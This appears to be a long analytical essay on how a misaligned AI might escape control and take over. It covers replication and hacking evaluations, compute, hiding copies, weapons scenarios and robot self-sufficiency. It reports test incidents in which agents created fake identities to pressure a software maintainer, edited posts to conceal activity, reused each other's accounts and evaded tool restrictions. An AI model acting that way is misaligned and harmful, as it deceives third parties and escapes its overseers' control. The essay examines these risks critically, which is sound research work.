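Other tests examine whether models replicate without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test that puts an AI agent in charge of a realistic cluster of servers and gives it an ordinary job, such as coping with heavy traffic, without mentioning replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) used a similar design on 21 models, and more than half showed a marked tendency to make too many copies of themselves under pressure. This is weak evidence about escape, because the agents were careless with resources but weren't trying to get away from anyone. Starting more copies is a normal way to deal with an overloaded service, and the agents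 already had permission to use the servers.

All these results concern models from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become so much better at hacking that *RepliBench*'s reassuring conclusion may be out of date, at least on whether a model could copy its own weights to an outside computer.

### Computing power and money

Rental prices give a rough idea of how much computing power a model would give up by escaping. If an advanced chip rents for $2 an hour, a thousand cost about $17.5 million a year. The largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of chips or more, and renting 500,000 at the same price would cost nearly $9 billion a year. Someone might rent a thousand chips through many small accounts without attracting much attention, but they couldn't rent 500,000 that way.

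A thousand chips could probably run hundreds of copies of a finished model at once, since running a model takes far less computing power than developing a better one. That might be plenty for fraud and hacking, but it would be very little for AI research. Within a year or so, the escaped model could be outdated and facing much more capable opponents. It would have to do something decisive before then, steal a newer model, or find far more hardware.

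The copies could get computing power by earning money, stealing money, or using other people's machines without permission. Honest work would attract the least attention, but it requires bank accounts and identities, and the models tested in *RepliBench* struggled with identity checks. Theft brings in money faster, but victims report it and investigators trace the money. Using machines without permission costs nothing, but the owners of expensive chips tend to keep them busy and notice when they slow down. Human accomplices could solve some of these problems by opening accounts in their own names.

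A black market could also help an escaped AI get computing power. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blames part of the recent growth in AI-assisted attacks on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to AI companies' models. This shows that buyers with something to hide can get computing power, though such sellers probably can't supply as much as a leading AI company has.

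### Spreading and getting caught

More hiding places make it harder for defenders to destroy every copy but easier to find at least one. Suppose defenders have a 1% chance each month of finding any particular hiding place, and that these chances are independent. With 100 hiding places, the chance that they find at least one in the first month is about 63%. With 500, it is more than 99%. Finding one copy would also make the others easier to find, because they would share the same weights and probably much of the same software and behavior.

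Even after one copy of a runaway model is found, others could remain. Conficker, a self-spreading program that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later, long after security researchers understood it. A runaway model could similarly hide dormant copies of its weights. But while Conficker was small enough to run on a neglected office computer, a leading AI model needs advanced chips, which are in far fewer places and mostly belong to companies that a government could order to search for it.

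In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a great effort to secure the internet would make it harder for AIs to hide code there. They also warn that extra time to prepare only helps if people use it.

### The December 2026 network test

The best recent evidence on AI models breaking into networks comes from Zero Energy, a simulated network that AISI built to resemble that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI followed many standard security practices and, unlike in its earlier tests, did not deliberately leave a weak route for models to find. Two OpenAI models still got through without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

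The newer model was also faster and cheaper, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this before in its simulated networks. An escaped model with a million dollars could pay for about 6,000 such attempts at $168 each, so a lack of computing power would not prevent it from attacking many companies.

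Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- No security team was watching or responding, so the result says nothing about whether the models could have avoided detection or kept their access.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but it was as if an intruder already had a foothold.
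- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search.

The missing safeguards matter less for this route than for misuse by criminals, since an escaped model would no longer be subject to its developer's filters. The missing defenders matter more, because an intruder that a security team notices on the first day may never get the 15 hours it needs, and this route requires the model to stay hidden for months. AISI still considers the result a minimum for what these models can do, because other methods of running them might work better.

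The company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, using real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% to 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. The best-protected targets may still be out of reach, but success rates at every lower level rose considerably in one model generation.

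### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during one of AISI's tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

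The agents were trying to complete a hard exercise, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to complete by legitimate means. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, turned off the developers' filters and set no explicit rule against involving outsiders. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. AISI couldn't yet tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

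AISI returned to that question in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

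The incident's main lessons for the escape route concern deception and coordination. An escaped model would need to fake identities and exchange messages with other agents, and the agents did both without being trained or asked to. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its security team spotted unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then shut everything down within an hour. A model that had already copied itself elsewhere would have been much harder to stop after a three-day start.

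Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic concluded in September that its models had kept to the exercise they were given in these incidents, and had not coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal what they did. Some even tried to stop the task. The AISI incident was worse in that agents reused each other's accounts and one disguised its activity.

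In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder set of cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents.

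None of Anthropic's four categories involves a model copying its weights or gathering resources for later. In all four, models treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task, which is dangerous but differs from wanting to be free of human control. Clear instructions may prevent much of this behavior. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes simulated tests in which the model's unsanctioned attacks fell from about 12% of runs to 0.4% when the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet. However, a model with hidden long-term goals might obey such a rule during tests and ignore it later.

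### From a network to a country

Even a model that could break into almost any company would be a long way from governing anything. When hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. The hackers could interrupt the supply, but they couldn't keep control of it against people with physical access to the equipment.

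AI could make such attacks more common. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, and that no earlier model had completed it. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These might kill people and cost billions. But a country's power stations, banks, armed forces and ministries run on many separate networks. To take over, an attacker would have to control enough of them at the same time and keep people from disconnecting the machines, restoring backups or going back to manual work.

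A runaway AI might instead threaten damage and demand concessions. This would reveal its existence and give governments a strong reason to search data centres and shut down any they couldn't confirm were free of it. The AI would also be threatening the power grid that its own chips run on. Blackmail might work better against a single company or official with reasons to keep quiet, and a few such targets could be quite useful to the AI.

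So hacking helps most with the early tasks of a takeover, which are getting resources and staying hidden, and much less with removing people's ability to fight back. In the book, Sable weakens humanity with a disease and then gains new technology, so escaping mainly gives it the freedom to prepare. Someone who thinks takeover by escape is likely must also believe that the AI could develop weapons, win human allies or build its own industrial base.

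### Attack and defence

Defenders can use AI too, and their full access to their own systems helps them find and fix flaws before an attacker does. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of its own research platform, and found a previously unknown error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The Linux kernel project, whose software runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). If software has a limited number of serious flaws and defenders find most of them first, better AI could eventually make networks safer.

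Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks attackers will benefit more from AI than defenders for now. Martin reports his conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". An attack gives an AI system a clear signal of success, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't, and the attacker loses little if an attempt fails. Defence often has no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

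In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. None of them exploited new kinds of weakness, however, and Martin reports that the NCSC still considers established security practices effective. The organisations most at risk were those that had neglected basic security. There are many of these, and a runaway model would need to break into only the least secure of them to find somewhere to hide.

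Chismon's argument concerns ordinary organisations, whose security teams can't risk breaking the systems they protect. Governments and AI companies would accept much more disruption to stop a known runaway AI. They could also use newer models with far more computing power. With these advantages, they could probably contain an escaped model that was only slightly better than people at hacking, as long as they found it early and the models they used to search for it were trustworthy.

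## Weapons and new technologies

An AI that could break into almost any network would still face billions of people who can unplug machines, run power stations by hand and bomb data centres. To take lasting control, it would have to remove their ability to resist. It might do this by using or threatening to use weapons of mass destruction, or by developing technology that people could not defend against. Weapons of mass destruction already exist, so an AI relying on them would need fewer new discoveries. But they tend to kill the workers and wreck the equipment that the AI depends on.

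### War, disease and a deal with the survivors

In his 2025 story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer describes how an AI could use weapons to take over. A company called OpenEye trains a model, U3, that comes to do most of the company's research and hides goals its developers didn't intend. U3 gains control of OpenEye's computers while the staff believe they are still in charge, and it sets up copies of itself outside the company. Up to this point, the plot resembles that of *AI 2027*, except that the AI also escapes.

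But humans still run the armies and factories, and could destroy U3 if they found out about it. So U3 deceives the United States and China into a war, then releases engineered diseases while governments are busy fighting. It has already recruited human helpers, who keep its machines running while the rest of society collapses.

U3 then bargains with the survivors. It can offer them safety and supplies in exchange for labour, or at least for an end to their attacks. As robots take over more of the work, U3 needs people less, so the survivors have less to bargain with. The story ends with a small part of humanity alive in places that U3 maintains for them.

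U3 needs governments to collapse, but it also needs some workers to survive and cooperate until robots can replace them. Frightened people might cooperate if U3 were their only source of safety.

Many parts of this plan could go wrong. Investigators might trace the deception or detect the preparations for the attack. A war between nuclear powers might destroy the data centres that U3 runs on. Its helpers might talk, or turn on it once they saw what they had taken part in. Some survivors would probably have the knowledge and motive to sabotage its power supply. U3 also gets only one attempt, because a failed attack would reveal that it was hostile.

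An AI might gain more by threatening to use such weapons than by using them. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman describes an AI that threatens mutually assured destruction with biological weapons and offers technology and other advantages to countries that collaborate. A government that refused would risk both an attack and falling behind neighbours that had accepted. If enough governments gave in, the AI could gain control with few deaths.

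An AI might be more willing than any government to carry out a threat to release a disease, because the disease couldn't infect it. But if the AI still needed human workers to maintain it, the disease would endanger them too, so governments might doubt that the AI would follow through. As with blackmail by hacking, the threat would also expose the AI while its enemies still had all their weapons.

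### RAND's three extinction scenarios

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study in May 2025 on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone was left to rebuild.

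They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched all of them, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- **Disease.** The team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach those too.
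- **Climate change.** Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases could, and they would persist for centuries or longer. The amount required is a few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year, but someone would have to manufacture it without international monitors discovering the purpose.

Disease would be a difficult way to cause human extinction, largely because even a tiny fraction of humanity is many people. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99994%.

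Vermeer's article is more reassuring than the report behind it. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The team couldn't tell whether extinction from disease was likely, and couldn't rule it out. They found the greenhouse gas scenario most convincing, calling it "a true extinction threat" that might disprove their hypothesis, but they weren't sure how AI would be instrumental in it.

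The RAND team identified four things an AI would need in any of the scenarios:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

The team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed, but thought it plausible that someone could create an AI that had them, perhaps unintentionally. The last of the four matters even after a successful attack, because the AI would still have to hunt down the survivors, and the infrastructure it ran on would almost certainly shut down as its workers died.

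Examining the threats one at a time probably makes extinction look harder than it would be. The report acknowledges that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single method had to kill everyone, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The report also covers only threats that people already know about.

### Killing many people, killing everyone and gaining control

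The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND set the wrong test. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), argues that those who take power by force usually show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, and seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI already in control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

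This is a strong objection to using RAND's study as evidence against a takeover, but the Dutch case is a weaker parallel than it seems. Germany was already winning a ground war and threatened to bomb other cities. More importantly, most Dutch people expected to survive an occupation. People who believed that an AI would kill them anyway would have little reason to surrender, so an AI might offer them terms, as U3 does. Germany also relied on Dutch officials and police to run the country, and Allied armies ended the occupation five years later, whereas no outside army would be left after a worldwide takeover.

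Mass death, extinction and control require different capabilities. Causing mass death might bring an attacker no power. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in about four years, yet the English and French monarchies survived and later resumed their war. A modern government that lost a third of its population to an AI's attack might well keep its army and use it to attack data centres.

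Extinction requires far more killing. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to either not learn about the threat or not respond in time.

To gain control, an attacker must break organised resistance and then prevent it from forming again. This could take many deaths or none. A remote village that survived a pandemic would matter a great deal to RAND's calculation, but it might be no obstacle to a takeover. A surviving missile submarine could matter much more. (Estimates of the probability of "doom" often mix these outcomes, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out.)

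Some AI researchers doubt that extinction through AI deserves much attention. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call it extremely unlikely in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay. They argue that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI with its energy, chips and network cables, so a superintelligent system would presumably see that it needed people and try to preserve them.

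They accept that this might change if machines could run the whole economy, from mines to chip factories. But they expect getting there to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software, and each major step would give people a chance to intervene. People could also intervene if governments began building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, which would be alarming whether or not superintelligence existed. An AI could also try to manipulate people into acting for it, and they respond that society should invest in training and software against manipulation, as it does against phishing emails.

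The argument from dependence is quite convincing as a reason to doubt that an AI would kill everyone tomorrow, but much less convincing as a reason to doubt that it would take over. An AI that needs electricians has a reason to keep them alive, but not to let them keep any political power, and it doesn't need all eight billion people. U3 depends on people for much of Clymer's story and still destroys their governments. People would also have real opportunities to intervene, but someone has to recognise each one and be willing to act. They may welcome a more automated factory as an economic success and see no reason to stop it.

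### Technology far ahead of human defences

Better weapons can make a battle extremely one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 12,000 opponents and lost fewer than 50 soldiers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a war with a superintelligence to be at least as one-sided. *We'd Lose*, the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics.

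Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the known laws of physics allow far more than anyone has built. Their main evidence is living things. A bacterium is a tiny factory that can copy itself in under an hour, and a tree builds itself mostly out of air and water using energy from sunlight. Evolution produced them by trial and error. It could only make small changes to what already existed, and it mostly used proteins, whose folded shapes depend on fairly weak bonds. A designer could choose stronger materials and plan many steps ahead. They therefore think machines on the scale of molecules could do what cells do and much more, including copying themselves in huge numbers. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised this idea, called molecular nanotechnology, in the 1980s.

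This argument shows fairly well that biology isn't the limit of what is possible, but not how long an AI would need to build a working machine. Molecules interact in ways that are hard to calculate exactly, so designers normally have to build something, see how it fails and try again. The dispute is largely about how many of these experiments intelligence can replace. If a project needs 500 experiments in a row and each takes a week, it will last almost ten years however fast the designers think. An AI that learned more from each experiment and simulated the rest might need only 25, which would take about six months.

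The best-known success in this area, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, supports both sides of the argument. For decades, biologists often spent months or years working out the shape of a single protein. In 2020 AlphaFold began predicting many of these shapes accurately from the protein's sequence alone, which some sceptics had thought would remain out of reach. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, and no comparable data exists for machines that nobody has built.

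More recent models can design some working hardware. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch before their release. Electronics is probably the easiest hardware to design on a computer, because engineers have reliable simulators and standard parts. The same models also solved two open problems in black hole physics, so a lack of theoretical ability may not hold back later systems for long. Building and testing molecular machines would still take laboratories.

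Specific proposals for molecular nanotechnology have little experimental support. A 2006 US National Research Council report concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would be, and called for experiments. In 2023 the pseudonymous physicist titotal reviewed research on building diamond-like machines atom by atom, one of the versions Yudkowsky has mentioned, and found that it had stalled well short of a useful device. Few people have worked on the problem, so this doesn't prove that a superintelligence would fail, but it hasn't been established that greater engineering skill would be enough to build a nanotechnology weapon.

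Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would find some decisive technology, so their conclusion does not depend on nanotechnology in particular. This also makes their argument very hard to test, because ruling out one technology leaves all the others.

An AI would also need an overwhelming weapon in large quantities. The British army at Omdurman had built a railway across the desert to bring in its supplies, and an AI would likewise need factories, or machines that could reproduce without them. Even then, superior weapons don't guarantee control. The United States had far better technology than the Taliban and left Afghanistan in 2021 without defeating them. However, the United States was trying to keep a friendly government in power while limiting casualties and spending to what its voters would accept, and a misaligned AI might not care about either goal.

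### What the biology tests measure

Most of the direct evidence on AI and weapons of mass destruction concerns whether AI helps people do biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of its kind. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that represent parts of the process of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters. The others had only the internet.

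Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

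People with AI did tend to get further before failing, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But over the weeks they became less confident that the models were useful. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

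The trial is reassuring about beginners using 2025 models, but it is only weak evidence about what a far more capable AI could do by itself, because much of what it measured was the beginners' own ability. An AI pursuing its own plan wouldn't have to explain the work to someone who couldn't recognise a bad answer. It could direct trained scientists or laboratory robots, check its own work and keep going for months. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, especially once people connect models to tools that automate laboratory work.

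The trial also left out some of the hardest parts. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. An AI acting alone would have to secretly obtain the laboratory and materials and coordinate the whole project. If it relied on untrained helpers, they might have the same trouble with hands-on skills as the participants did.

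Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons come closer to describing the ability that matters for a takeover. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new ones. A takeover would probably require the second ability, because governments have had decades to prepare for known weapons.

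During 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it became less sure over time. It called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and in November it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

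Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision and quotes some of the evidence for it. In one exercise, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around these weaknesses, and doubts that Anthropic's method would catch the change in advance.

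The wording of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe a model that assisted moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now describes one that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new version seems to set a higher bar. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, also points out that the decision depended on labour-intensive tests with human participants. These tests are slow and small, while models now improve within months.

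Experts may already be a greater concern than novices because they can judge a model's advice and carry it out, which the novices in the trial often couldn't. A misaligned AI without robots would need human helpers with those skills. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that "could support biological weapons development", though that wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended.

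Even a model well past CB-2 would have only part of what U3 has in Clymer's story. The threshold measures expertise, not whether a model could obtain materials secretly, find people willing to work for it, or keep its own computers running after an attack.

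## Replacing human labour with robots and factories

An AI that wiped out the world's electricians, miners and chip engineers would soon lose the computers it ran on, unless machines could already do those people's jobs. It could hardly build such machines in secret, but it might not have to, because people want robots and factories for their own reasons.

### What the AI would have to keep running

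Cotra describes what AI systems would have to do if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to run the power stations, and repair and eventually replace the equipment and buildings the AI systems depended on. At first, the AI systems could increase their numbers by improving their software so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, use lithography machines to etch circuits onto them, and build new data centres and power stations. The AI systems would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with their own pollution and with rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

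An AI might know how to do all this and still fail because nobody had built enough robots. Cotra doubts that this shortage would last long, and expects the AI industry to automate its own work within a couple of years of AI becoming capable of it. But there would probably be a period when nobody could tell whether the last human workers were replaceable. A cautious AI would have a strong reason not to attack during that period.

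The AI might not need the whole supply chain immediately. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year and it replaced none of them, more than half would still work after six years. With enough spare parts and robots, it could use those years to restart a chip plant. But the chips would need electricity throughout, so the AI would need robots that could run and repair power stations from the start.

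### How small the base could be

In the Asterisk debate, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Cotra thinks millions of robots might one day do most of this work, leaving only odd jobs for a few thousand humans. An AI could then rely on a small group of people it had coerced or won over.

Lee thinks the number would stay far higher, perhaps in the tens of millions, because the work is spread out. Even if a machine can do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables. Lee accepts that an AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

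Cotra and Lee disagree even more about timing. Cotra thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. His main reason is that robots' bodies are still much worse than ours. Human hands have excellent touch and control, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Lee also notes that the small delivery robots he saw on a university campus six years earlier already worked well but still aren't everywhere.

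Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. The history of remote control offers some support for this. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery with them. Clumsy hardware can evidently do skilled work if its operator is good enough. But people maintained those machines, so their record isn't evidence against Lee's point about durability.

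Lee also doubts that an AI would have all the knowledge it needed. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because much of the expertise is unwritten. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. In Lee's example, the experts disappear before anyone has learned their jobs, but an AI could work alongside them for years before attacking.

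### The arithmetic of an industrial explosion

Economies normally can't manufacture more workers, and building many more factories today would be pointless without people to staff them. According to Binder, this is why people consume about four fifths of what they produce. If robots could do all the work, an economy could use much more of its output to make robots and factories, which would then make more of both, a process called an industrial explosion.

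Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, expect it to have three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without them, and finally machines build things atom by atom. A simple formula describes growth at a steady pace:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

N0 is the number of working robots at the start, N(t) is the number after time t, and d is the time this number takes to double. Rearranging the growth formula gives the time needed to reach N robots, t = d × log2(N/N0).

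Suppose an AI needs 50 million robots and starts with 50,000, roughly the number of humanoid robots that companies are likely to ship in 2026. It needs to double that number about ten times. If people have already built a million robots for it, it needs only 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time (d) | From 50,000 to 50 million | From 1 million to 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |
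| 6 months | 5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 5.6 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 17 years |

The doubling time matters more than exactly how many robots an AI needs. An AI that started with 50,000 robots and doubled them every year would take about ten years to reach 50 million. If 5 million were enough, it would take a little over three years less. If the doubling time were three years instead of one, reaching 50 million would take about 20 years longer.

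Breakdowns lengthen the doubling time. If each robot could build one other robot per year but wore out after a year, the workforce would replace itself but never grow. Lee therefore pays close attention to repairs.

### Estimates of the doubling time

Binder bases his estimate on US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment each one uses. Assuming that machines replace every worker and that the economy reinvests everything it makes, he calculates that all the industries together could double in size about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. If half the output went to people instead, the doubling time would be 20 months. This growth requires no new technology beyond AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.

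This is good evidence that ordinary machinery could reproduce itself quickly, but it takes for granted most of what Lee doubts. The tables record a chip plant's purchases and leave out its engineers' knowledge. Growth would also be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, because power stations require so much capital.

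Other estimates are similar. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that fully automated factories using existing physical technology could copy themselves about once a year. They thought that before then, human workers directed by AI could raise output tenfold within a few years. *AI 2027* also gives about a year for a robot economy that doesn't trade with humans, and less for one that does. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *AI 2027* refers readers to earlier work by Forethought for much of the reasoning.

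*AI 2027* cites a car factory as one comparison, since it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But cars can't make more cars, and the factory relies on steelworks, mines and power stations that aren't counted in its weight. *AI 2027* also cites insects and plants, some of which multiply within weeks, as examples of much shorter doubling times. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling. An AI would probably need something like molecular nanotechnology to reach such speeds.

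### Robot production in 2026

Customers worldwide installed about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Companies shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, the year's total will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

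This growth is not yet an industrial explosion, because people still do the building and most of the robots aren't very useful. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) attributes most of the demand to research and marketing. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

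Conventional factory robots, mostly mechanical arms, are far more common, but their number is growing much more slowly. Factories now use 5 million of them, a little over twice as many as seven years ago, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would double in about ten years.

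Robot production could speed up a great deal if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. Denain and Rivière think that if a similar surge in demand for robots began at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

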